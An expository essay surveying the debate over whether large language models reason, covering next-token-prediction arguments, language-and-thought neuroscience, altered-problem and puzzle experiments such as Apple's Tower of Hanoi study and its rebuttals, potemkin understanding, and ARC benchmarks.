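Many people argue that because developers trained the model to predict the next token, predicting tokens is all it does, and it therefore can't be reasoning. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. Gottlieb and colleagues stress that they don't argue from the training task alone.

The argument's starting point is true. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) explains that every question to a model amounts to asking how a fragment of text might go on, even after fine-tuning. But in a later version of the paper, which Grzankowski and colleagues quote, he calls it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems that a model hasn't seen before.

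Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in the argument. One is that it ignores post-training. Garrin McGoldrick, in an example summarised by the education writer Stephen Downes, compares two chess programs. The first predicts the move a grandmaster would probably play. The second chooses the move most likely to win, and has learned partly from games it generated itself. Both produce a next move, but it would be strange to call the second a next-move predictor. Similarly, after reinforcement learning, a language model still gives each token a probability, but that probability reflects which responses earned rewards as well as how a human text would continue.

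Grzankowski and colleagues use the histories of two products to explain when something acquires a new function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children began playing with it, its makers added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to drive water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues found little evidence that its makers have changed the formula for that purpose, so they count it as a water displacer that happens to lubricate. Language models are more like Play-Doh, because developers have adjusted them to answer questions. That makes answering questions one of their functions, though something can have a function and perform it badly.

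The other mistake, which applies even to a base model, is to treat a system's training task as a full description of what the system does. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one model that answers questions about baseball and another that gives advice on baking. Both predict the next token, so next-token prediction can't explain why only the first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s. The explanation has to describe what each model has learned. And if the lowest level of description were always the true one, it would be wrong to say even that models predict tokens, because at that level they only multiply numbers.

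The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. *Beyond Pattern Matching* applies these levels to language models and places next-token prediction at the first. A child, a calculator, and a printed table of sums can all give the sum of 38 and 47, but that doesn't tell us what procedure each uses, such as whether it carries the one.

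### The comparison with natural selection

Biologists have had a similar dispute. The "gene's-eye view" of evolution, popularized by Richard Dawkins, holds that natural selection acts only on genes. Critics replied that genes are passed on only if whole organisms survive and reproduce, so describing only genes leaves out much of what happens. Grzankowski and colleagues compare tokens to genes, and sentences and answers to organisms. A model builds its answer from tokens, but it has also learned how tokens fit together over long stretches of text.

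Grzankowski and colleagues add that the comparison with evolution has a mathematical basis. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, a successful response gains weight, which makes it more likely next time. In evolution, a successful type leaves more offspring and forms a larger share of the population. If we treat the weights as population shares, the two processes follow the same pattern. But they conclude only that models also map networks of connections between tokens. Such a network might support reasoning or only very good association.

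The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, makes a bolder comparison with evolution. Natural selection shaped the human brain by favouring whatever helped people to survive and reproduce. Yet someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can choose celibacy. Similarly, a network trained to predict text needn't contain anything that resembles a calculation of which word usually comes next.

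Alexander admits that this comparison is slightly off, because evolution corresponds better to the companies that design the models. Next-token prediction is closer to what the brain does according to a theory called predictive coding, in which the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. If that theory is right, people are predictors at the same level as models. Alexander concludes that beneath the prediction, both humans and models do ordinary thinking.

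The comparison doesn't establish that much. Predictive coding is still a theory, and Alexander describes the match as close but not exact. Even if people and models learned in exactly the same way, they could learn different things, because people learn from a lifetime of sights, sounds and actions, while models learn mostly from text. Alexander also expects some differences, which he attributes to what each has had to predict.

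### What good prediction requires

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that good enough prediction would require something like reasoning, which is a stronger claim than the defenders' argument that prediction doesn't exclude it. In a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, he gave the example of a detective novel in which the model has to predict the murderer's name when the detective announces it on the last page. Knowing which names are common won't help much, so to do well the model has to keep track of the characters, their motives and the clues.

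Others have made the same point about different kinds of text. In their 2024 preprint, Goldstein and Levinstein note that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* observes that a doctor writing up a case only has to record that the patient developed a fever. A model predicting the word "fever" needs some idea of how the disease develops, so predicting a text can be harder than writing it.

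Training may not make a model good enough at prediction to identify the murderer, because it rewards average success over all tokens, and most tokens are nothing like the murderer's name. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens and five suspects. A model that gives each suspect a probability of 0.2 has a loss of −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, when the name appears, so solving the crime would reduce its total loss by at most 1.6. If the novel also has 5,000 commas, and predicting commas better reduces the loss by 0.1 on each, the total falls by 500, so training will teach the model a great deal about commas before it teaches it to solve murders.

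The small gains in prediction matter more once a model has learned the easy patterns, and developers can add mathematics and code to the training data, where more tokens depend on earlier steps. So Sutskever's argument gives some reason to expect that larger and better-trained models will track more of what lies behind the text. But it doesn't guarantee that training will find a general method when a collection of shortcuts would do nearly as well, or that the network can carry out that method. Researchers have proved results about what a transformer can and can't compute in a single pass.

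None of these replies shows that any particular model reasons. A program that only counts which word most often follows each pair of words also predicts the next word, and nobody thinks it reasons. Since the training task doesn't distinguish such programs from systems that might reason, researchers have to test what a given model can do or examine what happens inside it.

The answer may also depend on whether the question is about the model alone or the model together with its software. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives the example of GeneGPT, a model with access to genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

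### Language and thought in the brain

A more recent argument draws on evidence that people can think without using the parts of the brain that process language. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed this evidence in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024).

Some of the evidence comes from brain scans. Researchers first find a person's language network, a set of areas mostly on the left side of the brain, by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to strings of made-up words. The same person then does other tasks in the scanner. The network responds strongly when people listen, read, speak or write, but little or not at all when they do arithmetic, hold information in memory or solve logic problems. Even reading computer code, which resembles language, relies mainly on other areas.

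Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, but not which ones the task needs. To find that out, Fedorenko and colleagues looked at people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage such as a stroke. In a 2005 study by Rosemary Varley and colleagues, three men with severe damage to their grammar could still do arithmetic, including problems where the answer depended on brackets. Other people with severe aphasia can play chess, reason about causes, and work out what someone else believes. People can also speak fluently when their reasoning is impaired, as some people with intellectual disabilities do.

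Most of these patients with aphasia lost language as adults, after decades in which they could have used it to learn arithmetic and much else. Their abilities show that thinking can continue without language, but not that it could have developed without it. Fedorenko and colleagues therefore also discuss deaf children who grew up with little access to any language, spoken or signed, and could still reason in many ways.

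Fedorenko, with Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and other colleagues, also applied this distinction to language models in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024). They distinguished formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world and also requires reasoning, general knowledge and an understanding of other people. They judged that the models of the time had nearly mastered formal competence but were uneven at functional competence. They warned against assuming that a person or machine that is good at language must also be good at thinking.

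*Critique of some recent philosophy of LLMs' minds* objects that Mahowald and colleagues treat failures on particular tasks as proof that a model lacks an ability. The objection has some force, because a model can have an ability and still fail a task that calls for it. Mahowald and colleagues also judged models that are now several generations old. But neither point affects their warning that, if fluency and reasoning are separable in people, fluent text is poor evidence of reasoning in a model.

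Benjamin Riley, who writes about education and cognitive science, argued in *Large language mistake*, a November 2025 essay for The Verge, that language models imitate only the communicative function of language. Adding computing power, he argued, won't turn this imitation into thought. He wrote that people who lose language can still think, but a language model without language would have nothing left.

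The brain studies aren't enough to establish Riley's conclusion. They show that one part of the human brain handles language and that other parts do much of the thinking. But a language model is a general network trained on text, not a copy of the brain's language area, and its training text includes proofs, programs and worked solutions that people used those other parts to produce. Mahowald and colleagues themselves allow that a system might learn to reason through language. It also matters little that a model would have nothing left without language. A person who had never had any senses would have very little to think about, but thinking would still be different from sensing.

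Some evidence points to a similar division inside models. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used the neuroscientists' method of comparing responses to sentences with responses to made-up words to find units in language models that respond especially to language. Disabling these units damaged the models' language far more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen units. They also looked for units that specialise in reasoning, and found them in some models but not in others.

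In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) takes the success of language models as evidence for a closer link between language and thought. He argues that only AI systems with extensive training in language can draw sensible conclusions across many subjects, and he thinks this is because language leaves out so much. All of *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, little more than 30 seconds of poor-quality video. By keeping mainly the facts that people care about, language may make it practical to learn general reasoning from examples. Rothschild doesn't claim that human thought must work this way, and he considers it an open question how far language shapes human thinking and how far human thinking shaped language.

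## Do models still succeed when familiar problems are altered?

In an altered-problem test, researchers take a kind of problem that a language model usually solves and change it so that memory and surface cues no longer give the answer, but the reasoning required stays the same. A teacher does much the same by changing the numbers on a worksheet to see whether pupils have memorised the answers. The model's score should fall if its success depended on familiarity, but shouldn't change much if it was following the structure of the problem.

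A change can make a problem harder as well as less familiar. In base 9, for example, people carry at nine instead of ten, so 45 + 36 is 82. Five and six make eleven, which is one nine and two ones. The procedure is otherwise the one children learn at school, but most people would be slower at it and make more mistakes. A lower score in base 9 therefore doesn't prove that someone has only memorised sums in base 10. Success can also mislead, because once researchers publish an altered problem, it can enter the training text of later models, which may then solve it through familiarity.

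Researchers can also remove the part of a problem that should matter and see whether the model still succeeds. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment in which BERT, an early language model, judged whether one sentence followed from another. Researchers trained it on sentences they had corrupted until meaningless, and it still scored suspiciously well on meaningful ones. In another study, Claude 3.5 answered 76.8 per cent of a set of neurology quizzes correctly when it had both the brain scans and the written case descriptions, and the same percentage without the scans. It had evidently relied on the descriptions, though these may have been enough for a doctor too.

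### Early results and newer models

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues made this method well known with *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They altered 11 tasks, for example by asking models to add in unusual number bases or judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and other models consistently did worse on the altered versions, though often much better than chance.

Newer models can add in an unusual base, but not completely reliably. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on binary numbers, which use only 0 and 1. All three did worse on these than on decimal numbers. Long rows of near-identical digits may explain this just as well as unfamiliarity does.

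In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which each letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of messages that were likely pieces of text and only 13 per cent of unlikely ones. Its training affected the results, because a model that has learned which words usually occur together can use this to guess a message it has only partly decoded. When McCoy and colleagues later tested the reasoning model o1, it did much better overall but still had more trouble with unlikely messages.

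In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in word problems from school arithmetic, and in some versions added a detail that didn't affect the answer. In an invented example, Ana picks 12 apples on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, but four of Tuesday's apples are small. The total is 27, but a model that uses every number may subtract the four. Such details lowered accuracy by up to 65 per cent, though the fall was much smaller for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

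Some recent results are more favourable. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro did well at planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and still did well when the researchers disguised the task as a problem about a graph (a network of points and links). A model that relied on familiar wording about blocks should have failed the disguised version.

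Lappin is more sceptical of the evidence as a whole. Because models' accuracy falls on unfamiliar versions of a task, Lappin concludes that they rely mainly on sophisticated pattern recognition. But much of this evidence comes from older models, such as BERT, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and the size of the drop varies. When researchers moved RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, from one branch of computer science to another, its score for judging inferences fell by only about 2 per cent.

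### Apple's puzzles

The best-known dispute about altered problems began in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning models failed completely once puzzles became large enough. The researchers, also from Apple, kept each puzzle's rules the same and changed only its size. They distrusted the usual mathematics tests, partly because models had done worse on the 2025 AIME examination than on the 2024 one, while human candidates had done better. This suggested that some of the 2024 questions had been in the models' training data.

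They used four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** Discs of different sizes sit in a stack on one of three pegs. The solver moves the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** Red and blue checkers stand in a row on either side of a single gap. They have to change sides by sliding into the gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour, and can't move backwards.
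- **River Crossing:** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.
- **Blocks World:** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

Shojaee and colleagues used a program to check every move the models made in the puzzles. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its chain of thought, made a similar comparison between two DeepSeek models, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, both kinds solved almost none.

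Near that point the reasoning models also began writing shorter chains of thought, although they were well under their length limit. The researchers then put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of discs. They later got the same result with Checker Jumping, a less famous puzzle whose solution models are less likely to have memorised.

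The failures were also uneven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. In the Tower of Hanoi, it made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them. They concluded that the models lacked reasoning abilities that generalise beyond a certain level of complexity.

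### The replies

Lawsen (2025) argued that the experiment failed to distinguish the ability to reason from the ability to write out a long answer, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment written largely by Claude Opus. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the answer. At about 10 tokens a move, twelve discs need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, which is more than the 64,000 that Claude could write.

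But most models failed before nine discs, when the list of moves would easily have fitted. Lawsen replied that models sometimes cut long answers short on purpose, and cited one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This can't explain all the failures either, because the models also wrote down wrong moves. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues pointed out that with eight discs, which need 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came around move 40.

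Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was more damaging. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but the experiment had counted those cases as failures by the models. Shojaee and colleagues removed them. They noted that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, so the impossible puzzles had exaggerated the collapse but had not caused it.

Lawsen also asked models to write a program that would print the solution for fifteen discs, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. Claude, o3 and Gemini 2.5 were highly accurate in a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. They compared it to a student using software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. Their reply is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, which is a standard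 exercise in programming courses. But a correct program contains the general method, so the models evidently had the method in some form, even if they couldn't follow it for hundreds of moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried to settle the matter by repeating two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often going back and forth between legal positions without making progress.

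When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini only on solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The large puzzle has a simple solution: one pair stays in the boat and ferries the others across, one pair at a time, which takes 99 trips over and 98 back. With five pairs and a smaller boat, far fewer sequences work, so the solver has to search for one. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

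### Small errors in long solutions

The Tower of Hanoi is nearly the opposite case, with a simple rule and a very long answer. Ten discs need 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, that its mistakes are independent of one another, and that one mistake ruins the solution. Its chance of completing the puzzle is

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36

so a model that is wrong once in a thousand moves will fail nearly two times in three. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

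| Discs | Moves needed | Chance of success at 99.9% per move | Chance of success at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | practically 0 |

In each of the last two columns, the model follows the same rule with the same reliability throughout, but its success rate still falls sharply because a few extra discs make the answer many times longer.

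This undermines an inference that some researchers draw from such results. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models on nine kinds of puzzle and proposed that real algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, whereas pattern matching should fail abruptly. By that standard, a person who understood the Tower of Hanoi perfectly but made a mistake about once every hundred moves would count as a pattern matcher, because they would usually solve five discs and almost never solve eight.

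The calculation is a simplification, because a solver can notice and correct mistakes, and real mistakes may not be independent. Shojaee and colleagues tested one possible source of error, the random draw that selects each token, by having DeepSeek R1 always take the most probable token. Its performance still collapsed at eight discs, though it had solved 18 per cent of puzzles that size with the random draw. So unlucky draws weren't the main cause. But always taking the most probable token doesn't prevent errors when that token is wrong.

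Raju and Netrapalli studied this kind of error by asking models for the first moves of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten discs. They renumbered the discs at random so that a memorised answer would be useless, and gave the models a rule for choosing which disc to move. The solver writes the move number in binary and counts from the right to the last 1, and that position gives the disc's rank from smallest to largest. Move 12 is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. The rule is easy to apply, but accuracy fell sharply as the number of moves grew.

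Their explanation is that the model's attention mechanism is slightly imprecise. Over a long stretch of similar tokens, the imprecision accumulates until a wrong token becomes more probable than the right one. They derived a formula for accuracy that depends on the length of the task, c, a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which errors can plausibly go. With two such directions, it simplifies to

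accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.00001, accuracy is almost perfect for a length of 100, about 67 per cent for 300 and about 10 per cent for 1,000. Accuracy stays flat and then drops steeply, although the method has not changed. In tests on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, the formula fitted the results well for most tasks, while the simpler assumption of independent errors fitted poorly.

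A good fit doesn't prove that imprecise attention is the cause, and one result suggests otherwise. The formula failed completely when Gemini 2.5 Pro did ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model switches between methods depending on the length of the numbers, because the formula worked once they made the model follow a single method. Someone who understood addition wouldn't need to switch. Accumulated noise also doesn't easily explain why Claude went wrong earlier with twelve discs than with ten, or why Gemini still failed when it had to give only a few moves at a time.

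It would help to know what kind of mistake a model has made. In the experiments for *LEAD* (2026), models receive the strategy and must write down each move and the resulting position. Testers can then distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the discs.

Accuracy collapse is therefore weak evidence that a model can't reason, because it would result from either a general procedure with occasional slips or a collection of shortcuts that work only on small puzzles. Failure with the algorithm supplied is better evidence for a narrower conclusion, that these models couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure even when they were given it. Such a model could still meet Shea's standard for reasoning, which requires the same procedure for any content but doesn't require perfect execution. It would fail the practical test proposed by Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University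 and Google, who told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning.

### Have newer models overcome the problem?

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were wrong. He attributed them to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He gave no data, but said it would be interesting to repeat the tests. Subbarao Kambhampati thinks the Apple experiments exposed a real limit on how many steps a model can follow, and that newer models can follow more steps but haven't necessarily learned the algorithms.

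Utsho and colleagues found that models' accuracy often fell by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain level of difficulty. They also found that getting better at one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others. This second finding is stronger evidence against a general method of planning, since such a method should help with several kinds of puzzle. The results don't settle whether Bubeck is right, because the newest models tested, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, came before GPT-5.5.

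*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did on problems of different depths. (OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) At a depth of 15, Sol solved 10 out of 10 and Opus 6 out of 10. At 127, each solved 3 out of 100, and at 255, Sol solved one and Opus none. The results show that a model released after GPT-5.5 could still fail at long tasks, but they don't refute Bubeck's claim about Apple's results, because these weren't Apple's puzzles.

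When the model could write and run code, its success rate on the deep problems rose from about 1 per cent to 88 per cent. The combined system may be enough for someone who only needs the answer, but the result doesn't show how well the model would do on a long argument that no program can carry out, such as a legal or historical one.

### Easy questions, asked again

Easy questions, like long puzzles, can expose unreliability. Kelly and colleagues asked 136 families of easy questions, each made up of four versions that test the same ability. To pass a family, a model had to answer each version correctly four times. The five best models were right on about 97 per cent of single tries but passed only about 86 per cent of families.

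A model with an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each answer right would get all sixteen right for only about 61 per cent of families, since 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61. The real average was much higher, so the models must have been dependable on most families and made their mistakes on a few.

Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the errors, and giving the models more time to think helped much less with these than with errors on text. A model that miscounts the objects in a picture may still reason correctly from the wrong number. So most of these errors are poor evidence about reasoning, though they matter a great deal to anyone who relies on the answer. Kelly and colleagues chose kinds of question that some model had already failed, so the results don't show how often models go wrong in everyday use.

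### Do people make the same mistakes?

People also make mistakes on altered problems. The best-known example is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Participants have to say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

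The answer is A and 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule. The 4 doesn't matter, since the rule allows anything behind an even number. Usually only about one person in ten gets this right. Now suppose the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16. Most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The two problems have the same logical form, but the familiar content makes the second much easier.

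Content can also mislead people about whether an argument is valid. In the argument "All fish can swim. Trout can swim. So trout are fish," the conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. Replacing trout with ducks makes this obvious. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted 71 per cent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10 per cent of those with unbelievable ones. Psychologists call such influences content effects.

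Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found content effects in language models too. Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen's team tested models on the selection task, on arguments like the one about trout, and on simple inferences between sentences. The models were more accurate when the content supported the logic and made mistakes similar to people's when it didn't. They were also less confident on the problems that people took longer to answer.

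Defenders of the models use such findings to argue that these mistakes don't rule out reasoning, because people make them and can still reason. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a single failure on an altered problem as proof that a model can't reason, but it doesn't show that models do reason. People and models could make the same mistake for different reasons. People may accept the trout argument because what they know about trout interferes with a general ability to follow logic, while a model might have no such ability and simply produce conclusions that are common in its training text.

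Researchers can tell these explanations apart by testing whether performance improves under better conditions. Many people who choose the wrong cards understand their mistake once someone explains it, which suggests that they had the ability but didn't use it. Models should also be tested with some help. Lappin describes a study in which early models did worse than chance on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", where "holds" must agree with "man". Lampinen pointed out that people in such experiments had received instructions and the models had not. After seeing two example sentences, a small version of the model Chinchilla did at least as well as people.

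Other mistakes have no such human counterpart. Millière and Buckner note that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems can still fail on variations of the old riddle about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. Asked about one kilogram of metal and two of feathers, a model may still answer that they weigh the same. People can make this mistake too if they aren't listening, but they rarely persist in it after reading the question carefully. Limited memory, which explains many human errors, is also a weaker explanation for a model's error when the whole question is in its input.

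When people make the same mistake as a model, this matters only to the argument about whether models can reason. The answer is still wrong. A shared mistake may even be more dangerous, because a person checking the model's work is likely to miss errors they would have made themselves.

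## Do models use concepts, or only talk about them?

A pupil who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one, so a teacher who hears a good explanation may not test the pupil further. A language model has been trained on many explanations and might reproduce a good one without being able to use the concept. It would then make mistakes that a person who gave the same explanation would not.

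### Explaining a rhyme scheme

GPT-4o made a mistake of this kind in an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). It correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When the researchers told it to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme. When they asked, it seemed to recognise that the words didn't rhyme. The researchers call this pattern potemkin understanding, after the sham villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

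Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first defined the concept and then had to use it in three ways:

- **Classifying:** saying whether an example is an instance of the concept.
- **Generating:** producing an instance that also meets some extra conditions.
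- **Editing:** changing an example so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one.

The models defined concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Even after a correct definition, they failed 40 per cent of the generating tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. They also misclassified about 27 or 28 per cent of the examples. The published rate for classifying is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate, so that guessing, which would get half of these yes-or-no questions wrong, scores 1.

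Some of the tasks require more than understanding the concept. In game theory, an outcome is Pareto optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. In one task, the model had to produce a table of payoffs, for two players with three options each, that contained an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. Such a table has 18 numbers, and a person who understood the idea might need several attempts on paper. Gemini 2.0 failed every generating task in game theory for which it had given a correct definition, but only 18 per cent of those on psychological biases. Each model had at most nine generating tasks in game theory, so these figures are rough.

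Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to people. They use selected examples to argue that nobody who understood the concepts would fail in these ways. That claim is plausible for the rhymes but much less so for the payoff tables.

A further test avoids part of this problem by comparing a model only with itself. The model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then had to say in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini only 1 or 2 per cent. The researchers also had models write new questions related to exam questions they had answered correctly, then answer them and grade the answers. On this test o3-mini was only average, and Claude 3.5 did best of nine models, although it was second worst on the self-contradiction test. The two tests used different material, but the rankings differ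 so much that it is hard to believe both measure one general grasp of concepts.

Peter West and colleagues made an earlier version of this charge, in the opposite direction, in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023). They argued that models can produce expert-quality work and still do worse than people at answering questions about such work. People, by contrast, usually find it easier to understand a good essay than to write one. According to both arguments, a model can be strong in one ability and weak in another, even though the two go together in people.

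### What an exam assumes

This matters because developers test models with many exams designed for people, such as school and medical exams. An exam covers only a tiny part of its subject, but Mancoridis and colleagues argue that it can still measure a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so one good question will expose the mistake.

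They put the argument formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that takes any relevant statement or example and gives 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f\*. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that any human interpretation that agrees with f\* on S agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if

f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*

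so it passes the exam and still has the concept wrong.

Suppose a full test of the concept asked a pupil to say which of ten poems were haikus. If people only ever hold one of the two beliefs about syllables, a single well-chosen poem shows which one a pupil holds. But if a model could get any combination of the ten right or wrong, it would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of answers. One right answer would leave 512 patterns, and only one of those has all ten answers right.

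The argument identifies a real assumption behind exam scores, but its definition of potemkin understanding is very strict. A single wrong answer makes f differ from f\*, so a poet who once miscounted the syllables in a haiku would meet it. The definition doesn't allow for slips, which are the reason for separating performance from competence. The argument also treats a person's ability to define a concept correctly as good evidence that they can use it. Teachers know many exceptions. The physics undergraduates who sorted problems by their ramps and springs, for example, had just finished a course on the principles they overlooked.

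Mancoridis and colleagues accept that one definition may be too little evidence. They therefore looked only at cases where a model had also classified several examples correctly, and found that the model was only modestly more likely to succeed on ten further examples.

### Learning a rule from a few examples

Another way to test for concepts is to use puzzles whose rule nobody has stated, so there is no definition to recite. The best-known puzzles of this kind come from the AI researcher François Chollet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he objected to measuring intelligence by skill at particular tasks, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program may beat every human player but be unable to learn draughts. Chollet instead proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it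 already knows and how much practice it gets. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed fewer examples is more intelligent.

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, each showing a pattern before and after some change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on knowledge that Chollet thought nearly everyone has, such as what counts as an object, how to count, and simple geometry. An answer counts as correct only if every square in the grid is right.

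For several years, language models did badly on such puzzles. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found a large gap between GPT-4 and people. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes how quickly this changed. A 2024 competition offered $600,000 for a program that solved more than 85 per cent of a hidden set of puzzles. The best entry reached about 54 per cent, helped by extra training on many altered puzzles, which is the sort of practice that Chollet's definition discounts. Soon afterwards, an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 76 per cent of another set, and 88 per cent with more computing time. People average 64 per cent on a somewhat easier set.

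Chollet called the o3 result a breakthrough. He and his colleagues have since released a harder version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, and then ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the fixed puzzles with small games. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules by playing.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues, from Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, tested whether the models were solving such puzzles with the ideas the designers had in mind. They used an easier collection, *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023), which has 480 test grids, 30 for each of 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for the rule as well as the finished grid, and compared the results with those of people who had done the same puzzles.

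In one puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Models usually receive these grids as numbers, with a digit for each colour. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. For the made-up row 2 6 9, this rule gives the correct answer, 6. For 6 2 9, it still gives 6, although the middle number is 2. The digits are arbitrary labels, so their numerical order is irrelevant, and a person looking at coloured squares would have no reason to sort them.

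Claude's rule fitted all the demonstrations and produced the right answer. Beger and colleagues classed such rules separately from rules that captured the intended idea and rules that didn't fit the demonstrations. The table gives the results when models received the grids as numbers and could run code.

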